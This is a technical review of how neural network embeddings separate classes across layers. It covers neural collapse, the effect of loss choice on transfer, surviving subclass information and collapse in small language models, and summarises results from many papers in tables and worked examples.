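Suppose two classes differ in one coordinate, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Another 500 coordinates are unrelated to the class and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero in the first coordinate classifies 99.96% of examples correctly. But the average squared distance is 1,000.2 between examples of the same class and 1,004.2 between examples of different classes. Squared distances vary randomly by far more than this difference of 4, so an example's nearest neighbour is only slightly more likely than chance to share its class.

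If later layers shrink the 500 irrelevant coordinates tenfold, the average squared distance becomes 10.2 within a class and 14.2 between classes, and nearly every point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class. The best linear boundary is exactly as accurate as before.

The ResNet results fit this pattern. After the third of the four groups of blocks, Alain and Bengio's probe classified 49% of images correctly among 1,000 classes. At the corresponding point in Doimo and colleagues' deeper ResNet, only 10% of neighbours belonged to the same class as the image. The comparison is rough because the networks, images and numbers of classes differ.

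Part of the jump also comes from the nearest-neighbour score, which may hardly change as the distances change, then rise quickly once same-class distances become the smallest. Doimo and colleagues compared each layer with the output using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same examples. The linear version rose steadily from the early layers, while a version that gave weight only to very close neighbours rose late. This late rise was more abrupt the more the measure concentrated on close neighbours.

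The dataset also affects how abruptly the classes separate. With the same ResNet-152 design, the share of same-class neighbours rose more smoothly on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's many levels of categories. ImageNet's larger number of classes probably also makes the rise sharper, because a smaller share of the other examples belongs to the same class.

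Deep linear networks have no activation functions, so their layers can tighten the cluster each class forms but can't make the classes more linearly separable. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* proves that in such networks the within-class spread shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer, while the separation between classes grows in proportion to the number of layers. The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal and that the weights are as small as possible, evenly balanced between layers and close to low rank. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) has a similar result for the ratio of within-class to between-class spread, and reports a similar decline in trained networks with ReLUs.

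### Does every layer contribute equally?

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, report a very regular pattern in ordinary nonlinear networks. They measured D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), the within-class spread relative to the separation of the class means, and found that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where D_0 is the value for the raw input and ρ is a constant below 1. In fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. For a network with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

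The pattern holds only late in training and only for training examples. In an untrained network, D can increase with depth, and early in training the lower layers reduce it faster than the upper ones. In the 20-layer network, the pattern began to appear at about epoch 100 of 600. He and Su report that the pattern appears before neural collapse. They also found it in convolutional networks, although slightly less clearly, and in ResNets when they measured D after each block instead of each layer.

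A decline in spread by a constant factor per layer is compatible with the late jump in nearest neighbours, because a steady decline can still change the order of distances suddenly. It is harder to reconcile with Schilling and colleagues' result that networks of different depths follow the same curve and then level off, though the measures differ and He and Su trained for a long time to fit the training set closely. According to the *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, the amounts of noise and nonlinearity determine whether the layers separate the data evenly or the deep or shallow ones do most of the separation.

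Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, divide networks into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, the tunnel, mainly compress the result. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 in the table is a larger dataset with ten classes:

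| Network | Total layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

Inside the VGG-19 tunnel, examples moved closer to their class means and the means moved further apart. The number of dimensions the embeddings occupied fell to about the number of classes. In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of total depth, which resembles Schilling and colleagues' common curve. Probe accuracy can level off even while D keeps falling by the same factor at each layer, because probe accuracy has a ceiling.

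Tasks with more classes had shorter tunnels, while the number of training images made little difference. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, with 1,000 classes, has no tunnel by this criterion, even if the last probe's accuracy of 69% is taken as the final accuracy, because the probe before it reached only 61%, which is 88% of 69%. So the claim that later layers mainly compress applies best to large networks on tasks with few classes.

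The network still relies on the tunnel. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values, accuracy fell sharply, even though the layers before it already separated the classes. But the tunnel's compression removes information that could help with other tasks. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes on the networks' layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel usually did best.

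## Do other losses separate classes more, and what does that cost?

Several other losses, and some small additions to cross-entropy, separate the training classes more than plain cross-entropy does. They usually make an image classifier slightly more accurate on those classes, but its embeddings often become less useful for distinguishing classes that were not in the training data. The size of this decline depends on the layer, the new classes and the loss, and can't be predicted from class separation alone.

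### Nine losses on one network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks per loss. They computed the class separation index R² on the training images. To test transfer, they trained a linear probe on each network's embeddings to recognise the classes of another dataset. The last column shows the probe's accuracy on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car.

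| Loss | What it changes | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Cars accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | Gives the wrong classes a small target probability | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 |
| Dropout | Randomly sets parts of the embedding to zero | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 |
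| Logit normalisation | Fixes the length of the list of logits | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 |
| Extra weight decay | Penalises the head's weights more | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 |
| Logit penalty | Penalises large logits | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | Uses cosines between embeddings and weight vectors as logits | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | Pulls the logits toward fixed targets | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 |

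Plain cross-entropy separated the classes least. Its R² of 0.349 means about 65% of the variance is within classes when every embedding is scaled to length one. All the alternatives except squared error were significantly more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet, by up to 0.9 percentage points.

But the embeddings from plain cross-entropy transferred best to most of the eight other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between R² and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Nearest-neighbour classification showed the same trend. On photographs of food, its accuracy was 60.9% with cross-entropy and 27.7% with squared error. Kornblith and colleagues found the same relationship in Inception v3, a network with a different design.

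### How a loss limits the spread within a class

Cross-entropy stops changing an example's logits once the network is confident about it, so examples of one class can keep very different logits. Squared error keeps changing the logits until they match their targets. In Kornblith and colleagues' version, the target is 60 for the correct logit and 0 for the others, so the loss penalizes a correct logit of 80 as much as one of 40. This explains why squared error leaves less variation in the directions that affect the logits, but not why it leaves less in the directions that don't affect them.

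Cosine softmax allows a more controlled test, because one setting changes how much spread the loss tolerates. It divides each cosine by a number called the temperature, τ, before applying the softmax. Suppose an embedding is at right angles to all 999 wrong weight vectors and has cosine c with the correct one. Without biases, the probability of the correct class is

exp(c/τ) / (exp(c/τ) + 999).

To reach 99%, c must be about 11.5τ. At a temperature of 0.01, an embedding can therefore be 83 degrees away from its class's weight vector and still have almost no loss. At 0.08 it must be within 23 degrees. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks at eight temperatures, four of which appear here with the angle from this calculation:

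| Temperature | Angle for 99% confidence | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Cars accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83° | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
| 0.03 | 70° | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 |
| 0.05 | 55° | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 |
| 0.08 | 23° | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

ImageNet accuracy hardly changed from 0.04 upward, while R² kept rising and transfer kept getting worse, so a poorer classifier can't explain the poorer transfer. The network at 0.01 was the least accurate on ImageNet but had the best embeddings for nearly every other dataset.

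Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, studied the same setting but called it the scale factor, which is one divided by the temperature. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Training accuracy was 99.97% with a scale factor of 2 and 100% with a scale factor of 64, but the average cosine within a class fell from 0.998 to 0.53.

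Li and colleagues prove that sigmoid cross-entropy has the same simplex optimum as ordinary cross-entropy at every scale factor. The losses differ in how quickly training approaches that optimum. Once the network classifies the examples correctly, the remaining gradient shrinks exponentially as the scale factor grows. On MNIST with a scale factor of 9, ordinary cross-entropy took 1,448 epochs to come close to the simplex, and sigmoid cross-entropy took 53.

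A small example shows why the sigmoid version is faster. If the correct logit is 1 and the two wrong logits are −5, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.995, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The sigmoid turns each logit z into a separate probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is 0.73 for the correct class. Under both losses, the size of the gradient on the correct logit is one minus the correct class's probability, so it is more than 50 times as large with sigmoid cross-entropy.

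### Why separation peaked early under cross-entropy

Kornblith and colleagues also followed R² on the training images during one run for each loss. Under cross-entropy it peaked at epoch 32 and then fell. Under every other loss it was highest at the end. This seems to conflict with Papyan and colleagues' finding that the spread within classes keeps shrinking late in training, but the experiments differed in several ways:

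| | Kornblith and colleagues | Papyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Full ImageNet | Seven datasets, with ImageNet cut to 600 images per class |
| Augmentation | Random crops and flips | None |
| End of training | Best accuracy on held-out images (epoch 146) | Epoch 350, or 300 for ImageNet |
| Measure | R², which counts spread in all directions | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C, which counts only directions in which class means differ |

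Most importantly, training of the cross-entropy networks stopped at epoch 146, when they classified 93.6% of their training images correctly. Papyan and colleagues place the start of the terminal phase on ImageNet at 99.6%, so the fall in R² happened before the period in which they reported collapse.

In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues apply the neural collapse measures to the final networks, and by these measures too, the cross-entropy networks had not collapsed. Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C, which would be 0 at full collapse, was 21.2 under cross-entropy, 9.0 with label smoothing and 2.7 with the logit penalty. Under cross-entropy, the cosines between centred class means differed from the simplex value by 0.084 on average.

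The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the variance between classes stays at 1, while the variance within classes falls from 1 to 0.5 along the directions in which the class means differ and grows from 1 to 2 in all other directions. If the embeddings have equal length, R² falls from 0.33 to 0.29, even though the spread that Papyan and colleagues measured has halved. Xu and Liu saw spread shrink and grow in this way in their own ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The same pattern may explain the fall in R² here, but Kornblith and colleagues report Papyan and colleagues' measure only for the end of training.

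The effect of augmentation is less clear. When Kornblith and colleagues used stronger augmentation, R² under cross-entropy hardly changed, rising from 0.349 to 0.353. They did not train without augmentation, so their results don't show whether ordinary crops and flips lower R².

Longer training does not always produce collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs with augmentation. The network trained with cross-entropy reached perfect training accuracy, but their measure of the distance between training examples of the same class levelled off at 1.05, whereas full collapse would give 0.

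### Which new tasks suffer

The choice of loss mainly affects the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to compare networks trained with different losses, and found little difference before about the 13th of the 16 blocks. In the final embedding, 92.8% of the activations were non-zero under cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% under logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

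Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network on the new dataset, changes these last layers and removes most of the difference. After fine-tuning, accuracy on Stanford Cars was 91.3% for the cross-entropy networks and 91.4% for the squared-error ones. The nine losses' average accuracies across all eight datasets ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%. Greater class separation therefore mostly hurts people who use the embeddings without fine-tuning, for example to search or cluster images.

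It also depends on whether the new classes resemble the old ones. Kornblith and colleagues counted how many classes in each dataset have a counterpart in ImageNet. Setting these counts beside the probe accuracies (in percent) shows a clear trend:

| New dataset | Classes with a counterpart | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 | 92.4 | 82.2 | 10.2 |
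| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 25 of 37 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61 of 100 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 20.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 39 of 397 | 62.0 | 39.9 | 22.1 |
| Food-101 | 7 of 101 | 74.6 | 39.8 | 34.8 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 11 of 500 | 55.4 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 0 of 196 | 60.3 | 15.3 | 45.0 |

A little extra separation helped on Pets, where label smoothing raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%. More separation also helped on ImageNet itself. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the heads and trained new ones for the same 1,000 classes on 40,000 images, the cross-entropy embeddings gave the worst results. They conclude that highly separated embeddings are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

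In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why similarity between classes should matter. They analyse a very wide two-layer network after one gradient step on squared error. With two training classes, the learned part of the embedding depends on an input x only through β · x, where β points from one class's mean input to the other's.

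Suppose β is (1, 0) and three unseen classes have their means at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, 0). Then β · x is 2, 2 and −2 at these means. The learned part of the embedding separates the third class from the other two, but not those two from each other, because they differ only in the second coordinate. In general, an unseen class forms a tighter cluster the more strongly its mean lines up with β in either direction. Two unseen classes move apart if they are on opposite sides of the training boundary and together if they are on the same side.

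A network trained on ImageNet might merge the embeddings of similar cars for the same reason, if the cars all resemble one ImageNet class. The theory covers only one step of training with squared error, so it can't show how strong this effect is after full training with cross-entropy. But experiments by Yoo and colleagues on real photographs are consistent with this explanation. Unseen classes usually clustered better when the training classes came from the same domain, and adding unrelated training classes did not help.

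### Does more collapse always mean worse transfer?

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared two layers of the same network, which avoids the differences between separately trained networks. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with a projector (a few extra layers) between the encoder and the head. The table shows Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C at each layer and the average error on eight new datasets:

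| Head | Layer | Within-class spread | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a simplex | Projector | 0.088 | 84.4 |
| Fixed as a simplex | Encoder | 3.794 | 57.4 |
| Trainable | Projector | 0.393 | 66.4 |
| Trainable | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.9 |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer transferred much worse. But the more collapsed of the two encoders transferred better, so the amount of collapse can't be the only thing that affects transfer.

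The collapsed layer, the projector, was better at detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. With the fixed head, the average detection error was 69.5% at the projector and 90.6% at the encoder. Li and colleagues also report better detection of unknown classes with sigmoid cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. Tight clusters may make it easier to notice that an image doesn't fit any known class, even if they make it harder to tell which new class it belongs to.

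Koromilas and colleagues report the clearest exception to the trade-off. Their loss compares each class's weight vector with the embeddings in a batch, after scaling all the vectors to length one. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the distance between same-class examples to 0.06, from 1.05 with cross-entropy. In separate transfer tests on eight datasets, it averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.0% for cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues' method, which fixes the head as a simplex, produced less collapse than the new loss, with a distance of 0.61, but transferred much worse, averaging 54.6%.

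These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kornblith and colleagues. Both groups tested a form of cosine softmax on Stanford Cars, where it lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 36.7% for Kornblith and colleagues but raised it from 25.9% to 29.7% for Koromilas and colleagues. One possible reason is that the cross-entropy networks of Koromilas and colleagues were much weaker, with less than half the accuracy on this dataset. Kornblith and colleagues also averaged over eight networks per loss and chose the stopping point for each loss separately, so their comparison deserves more weight. Still, together with the encoder results of Harun and colleagues, the Koromilas result shows that we can't use R² or a collapse measure to rank embeddings for a new task without testing them directly.

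Too little class structure also hurts. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, mix the supervised contrastive loss, which on its own has the same collapsed optimum as cross-entropy, with a version that ignores the labels. The second loss treats every image as its own class and pushes all images apart. If α is its share of the mixture, and each of the C classes has many examples, the best arrangement keeps some spread within classes exactly when

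α > C / (C − 1 + exp(C / ((C − 1)τ))).

For ten classes, α must exceed 0.55 to avoid collapse at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9. Collapse is therefore easier to avoid at a lower temperature, which also left more spread under cosine softmax.

Lee and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1 and tested them on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with labels only (α = 0), 69.1% with an equal mixture and 63.1% without labels (α = 1). The average variance within classes was 0.014, 0.133 and 0.830 respectively. Classes collapsed almost completely with labels only, but accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than with the equal mixture. This is perhaps because the variances describe the output of a projector that Lee and colleagues removed before testing transfer, and the encoder's embeddings may have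 kept more of the differences between images of the same class.

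## What differences survive among examples of the same class?

Embeddings usually keep some information about an input beyond its class, even when the embeddings of each class look like a single point. How much depends on how varied the examples of a class are, and on the network, the layer and the loss. Most experiments test this with subclasses, finer categories that the training labels leave out, such as cat within animal.

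### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, with weight decay, until it made no errors on the training images. By the usual measures, the network's embeddings collapsed into five tight clusters whose means were close to a simplex arrangement.

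They then tried to recover the original ten labels from these embeddings:

1. Take the training embeddings of one merged class and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
2. Split the result into two clusters with k-means. Doing this for all five merged classes gives every training image one of ten reconstructed labels.
3. Train a linear probe on the full embeddings to predict the reconstructed labels.
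4. Test the probe on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, matching clusters to class names in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A network that could recognise only the five pairs would get about 50% by guessing within each pair. Choosing the best match in step 4 would barely raise that figure, because each pair has only two options and 2,000 test images.

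The original classes became distinct early on, and training on the merged labels later brought them closer together. But even after 1,000 epochs, images of the same original class were closer to each other than to images of the class they shared a label with.

Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The embeddings first formed ten clusters, and the two halves of a class stayed relatively close even after the network had learned to tell them apart. So both the labels and the images affect the final arrangement.

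A DenseNet gave similar results to the ResNet, but the last hidden layer of a VGG network showed no sign of the original classes at any stage of training.

### How collapsed classes can hide subclasses

Measures of collapse compare the spread within a class with the distance between classes. Whether subclasses can be recovered depends instead on how far apart they are relative to the spread within each subclass.

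Suppose two classes have their means at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the means are 1 apart. Each class has two equally common subclasses, one shifted up by 0.01 and the other down by 0.01. Individual examples vary around their subclass centre with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each direction. The variance ratio is then

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) = (0.01² + 2 × 0.001²) / 0.5² ≈ 0.0004.

This is far below Rupa's 0.01 threshold for collapse. Yet the two subclass centres are 0.02 apart, or 20 standard deviations. A boundary halfway between them would almost never misclassify an example, and nearly every example's nearest neighbour would belong to its own subclass.

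Yang and colleagues measure subclass structure with the average squared distance between examples of different subclasses in the same class, divided by the average squared distance between examples of the same subclass. A value near 1 means no structure. The table shows this ratio for the example, and for a version in which both the offsets and the noise are ten times smaller:

| Measure | Offset 0.01, noise 0.001 | Offset 0.001, noise 0.0001 |
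|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | 0.000002 | 0.00000002 |
| Subclass distance ratio | 101 | 101 |

A class can therefore keep shrinking without losing its subclasses, as long as the subclasses shrink at the same rate as the distance between them. The subclass information disappears only if the noise becomes as large as the offsets, all the embeddings become exactly equal, or rounding removes the differences. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004, which is larger than the 0.002 gap between subclasses in the smaller version.

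Small distances inside a class can carry information that is hard to see in an ordinary plot. If the two class means were 10 centimetres apart on paper, the subclasses would be 2 millimetres apart, and dots of normal size would merge. With more classes, a plot of the two directions of greatest variance would probably leave out the subclass direction. In such a plot, the embeddings from the CIFAR-10 experiment formed five clusters, and the two subclasses in each cluster became visible only when Yang and colleagues plotted each merged class separately.

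### Where the subclasses come from

Cross-entropy loss does not favour grouping by subclass. If two training images of the same class swapped embeddings, the average loss would stay the same. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, prove the same property for a contrastive loss designed to spread out each class, provided the encoder can produce any arrangement. Lee and colleagues show that when their mixture of contrastive losses avoids collapse, its best arrangement puts all examples of a class at equal distances from each other, so the class is spread out but has no subclasses.

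The grouping must therefore come from the encoder and the way it is trained. As an earlier section explained, a training step on one image also moves the embeddings of images with similar activations, so similar images tend to stay together. Data augmentation can strengthen this effect. Chen and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, then trained a linear probe to predict the ten original classes. For networks trained with their spreading loss, the probe's accuracy was 77.1% with augmentation and 41.7% without it.

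Yang and colleagues prove that subclasses can separate in a small network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four clusters whose means are orthogonal and have length τ. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1. Only the hidden weights are trained, and each hidden unit's output is roughly a³/3, where a is the inner product of its weights with the input.

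Let a now stand for a unit's inner product with the mean of cluster 1 or 2. If the noise is ignored, each training step of size η increases it by about

η τ² a² / 8.

The increase is always positive, so a positive value grows faster and faster, while a negative one moves toward zero. Suppose a unit starts at 0.1 for cluster 1 and −0.1 for cluster 2. By the time the first value has grown to 0.5, the second has moved to about −0.056. Because the output depends on the cube of these values, the unit now responds about 700 times as strongly to cluster 1 as to cluster 2. About a quarter of the units start with this combination of signs and another quarter with the opposite one, so the hidden layer separates the two clusters even though they have the same label.

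The theorem explains how subclasses can separate early in training, but not why the separation lasts for 1,000 epochs. It covers a limited number of steps and uses a loss that resembles cross-entropy only while the network's outputs are small. It also applies only when the number of examples is far below the cube root of the input dimension. For inputs of a million numbers, that means far fewer than 100 examples.

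### Which subclasses are easiest to recover?

The pairs in the CIFAR-10 experiment were unusually easy to separate because an airplane and a dog have little in common. Yang and colleagues found weaker separation when they trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When the researchers assigned the 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the subclasses separated much better.

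In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) tested this on larger images. They used BREEDS, a set of ImageNet classes arranged in a hierarchy by visual similarity, with four subclasses in each superclass. They trained networks on the superclass labels alone, then clustered the embeddings of held-out images within each superclass.

One of their scores was purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. For the last hidden layer of a VGG-16, their preferred clustering method reached a purity of 0.364 to 0.377 on three versions of the dataset. That is close to chance, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and four random clusters of them would have a purity of about 0.31.

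Recovery improved greatly when Nguyen and Kornblith assigned subclasses to superclasses at random, in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural group by its shared features, but has to learn separate features for each member of a random one. Other choices also mattered:

| Choice | Effect on subclass recovery |
|---|---|
| Layer | Generally improved toward the output in ResNet-50, but peaked at the first of three fully connected layers in VGG-16 |
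| Normalisation | Adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 helped the middle layers, but the best layer's score did not change |
| Loss | Squared error matched cross-entropy in most layers and did worse in the last few |
| Architecture | A vision transformer did worse than ResNet-50 |

The peak in an earlier layer of VGG-16 may explain why Yang and colleagues, who examined only the last hidden layer, found no subclasses in their VGG network. The result for the vision transformer is harder to interpret because the model also did worse on the training task. Its accuracy on one set of superclasses was 81.3%, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50.

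The layer or loss that gave the best clusters was not always the one that gave the best results with linear probes. Nguyen and Kornblith took the networks that Kornblith and colleagues had trained with nine losses and clustered their embeddings of new datasets. Plain cross-entropy had given the best results with linear probes, but dropout, label smoothing and sigmoid cross-entropy often gave better clusters, especially for breeds of cats and dogs. Squared error again gave the worst results.

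Networks that differed only in their random starting weights recovered the subclasses about equally well, but usually grouped the images differently. The groupings agreed much more closely in the last layers of networks trained on random superclasses, where the clusters also matched the true subclasses best. A cluster found in a single network may therefore be specific to that training run.

### When training erases subclasses

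*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a supervised contrastive loss can remove subclass information completely. In the paper's theory, each input has a class feature (dog or cat, say), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature and noise. The encoder is linear, and there are far more input dimensions than training examples.

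Every solution that minimises the loss maps all training examples of a class to the same point, but the solutions can differ in how they map new examples. Suppose the encoder gives the subclass feature a weight of 1, so that a fluffy dog adds 1 to some coordinate of the embedding. If a training image of a fluffy dog has noise of size 2 in an input dimension where no other image has noise, a weight of −0.5 on that dimension cancels the 1. A new image of a fluffy dog has its noise in a different dimension, so the 1 remains and a linear probe can recover the subclass.

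The minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared weights. It gives the subclass feature a weight of zero, because encoding the feature and then cancelling it would increase that sum without reducing the loss. In this solution, no linear probe can predict the subclass of new examples better than chance.

Xue and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends toward such simple solutions, but they do not prove it. They found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with the supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. A probe's accuracy on the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while superclass accuracy did not. In a separate comparison, subclass accuracy was 26.1% with this loss and 41.4% when they combined it with a loss that ignores labels. Identifying every superclass correctly and guessing among its five subclasses would give 20%.

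This result does not carry over directly to networks trained with cross-entropy, because the theory uses a spectral contrastive loss, which Lee and colleagues note is rare in practice. That loss penalises any difference between training embeddings of the same class. Cross-entropy has no effect on differences in directions that don't change the head's output, and its effect on other differences shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. Weight decay can still favour solutions with small weights, but in the ResNet-18 of Yang and colleagues it had not removed the differences between subclasses after 1,000 epochs.

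Chen and colleagues compared the two losses directly. They trained small vision transformers on broad classes and then trained a linear probe on the subclasses. The contrastive networks also had a cross-entropy head during training, so the comparison shows the effect of adding the contrastive loss:

| Dataset | Broad classes | Subclass accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Subclass accuracy, contrastive loss added (%) |
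|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.1 | 51.8 |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

Cross-entropy does not always preserve subclasses better than the contrastive loss. Its advantage was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the contrastive loss did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that classes collapse more easily when there are fewer of them.

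### Position, size and other properties

Embeddings can also keep properties that vary continuously, such as an object's position. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, applying a linear map to a classifier's embedding recovers all the factors that generated the input.

In their theory, a vector z of length one holds these factors, and each class c has a central direction v_c. Inputs of a class cluster around its direction, more tightly the larger a constant κ is. With equally common classes, the probability of class c given z is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax reproduces these probabilities, which requires

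(w_c − w_k) · h = κ (v_c − v_k) · z for every pair of classes.

If there are enough classes in sufficiently different directions, these equations determine z from the embedding h.

This is consistent with neural collapse because the classes here overlap. Many inputs could belong to several classes, so the network needs to keep the details of z to give each class the right probability. When every input clearly belongs to one class, this need largely disappears. In simulations with 100 classes and five-dimensional vectors z, a linear map from the embedding explained 99.7% of the variance in z at κ = 5 but 65.5% at κ = 50, where the classes were much tighter.

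Reizinger and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to name the category of objects in synthetic images, then used linear maps to predict other properties. In one dataset, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99 from the embeddings and 0.21 from the raw pixels. For horizontal position in a set of real photographs, the correlation was 0.83 from the embeddings and 0.14 from the pixels.

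Networks trained on ImageNet gave similar results. Linear probes on their embeddings did significantly better than chance at predicting most of the properties that people had annotated in the photographs. Some of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels, so their presence in an embedding does not show that training preserved them.

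## Do language models trained on next-token prediction cluster in the same way?

Language models cluster more loosely than image classifiers if we group their embeddings by the token that comes next. Theory and small experiments suggest that models trained for a long time instead group texts by the whole set of tokens that could come next. Early in training, models can also group texts by features that never appear in the labels.

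### Every token is a class

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This is classification with one class for every token in the vocabulary. The input is the text so far, or context, and the label is the next token. "The cat sat down" gives three training examples: "The" with the label "cat", "The cat" with the label "sat", and "The cat sat" with the label "down". The network turns each context into an embedding, which researchers often call a hidden state. The head has one weight vector per token, and the loss is cross-entropy.

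Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions that neural collapse normally requires and that language modelling doesn't meet. They illustrate them with TinyStories, a collection of about 2.1 million children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote:

| Usual condition | Language modelling on TinyStories |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than there are dimensions | 29,233 tokens, but only 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
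| Equally many examples per class | 16,000 per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Similar inputs have the same label | Over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these |
| Training continues toward zero loss | Usually a few passes through the data at most |

More training or a larger network can't fix the third problem. If a comma follows "Once upon a time" 75% of the time, the average loss at that point can't fall below 0.56, even for a perfect model. The network also gives identical contexts identical embeddings, so the phrase's embedding belongs to the class of every token that follows it. If each of those classes shrank to a point, it would have to be the same point for all of them.

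### Collapse in small language models

Wu and Papyan trained transformers of 30 sizes, from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. The models had 1 to 12 layers and trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, with weak or strong weight decay. For each token, Wu and Papyan averaged the embeddings of all the contexts that the token follows, then measured collapse around these class means.

A simplex arrangement is impossible with so many classes, so they also measured how evenly the class means spread over a sphere. The table shows how each property changed with model size and training, and how closely it was related to the loss on held-out stories:

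| Property | Larger models and longer training | Relation to held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | Fell, more with width than with depth | Strong |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improved | Some |
| Equal angles between class means | Average cosine fell to about 0.001, but the cosines became more uneven | Noisy |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improved consistently | Stronger than for equal angles |
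| Alignment of the head with class means | No clear trend with width | Negligible |
| Agreement between the head and the nearest-mean rule | Generally rose | Strong |

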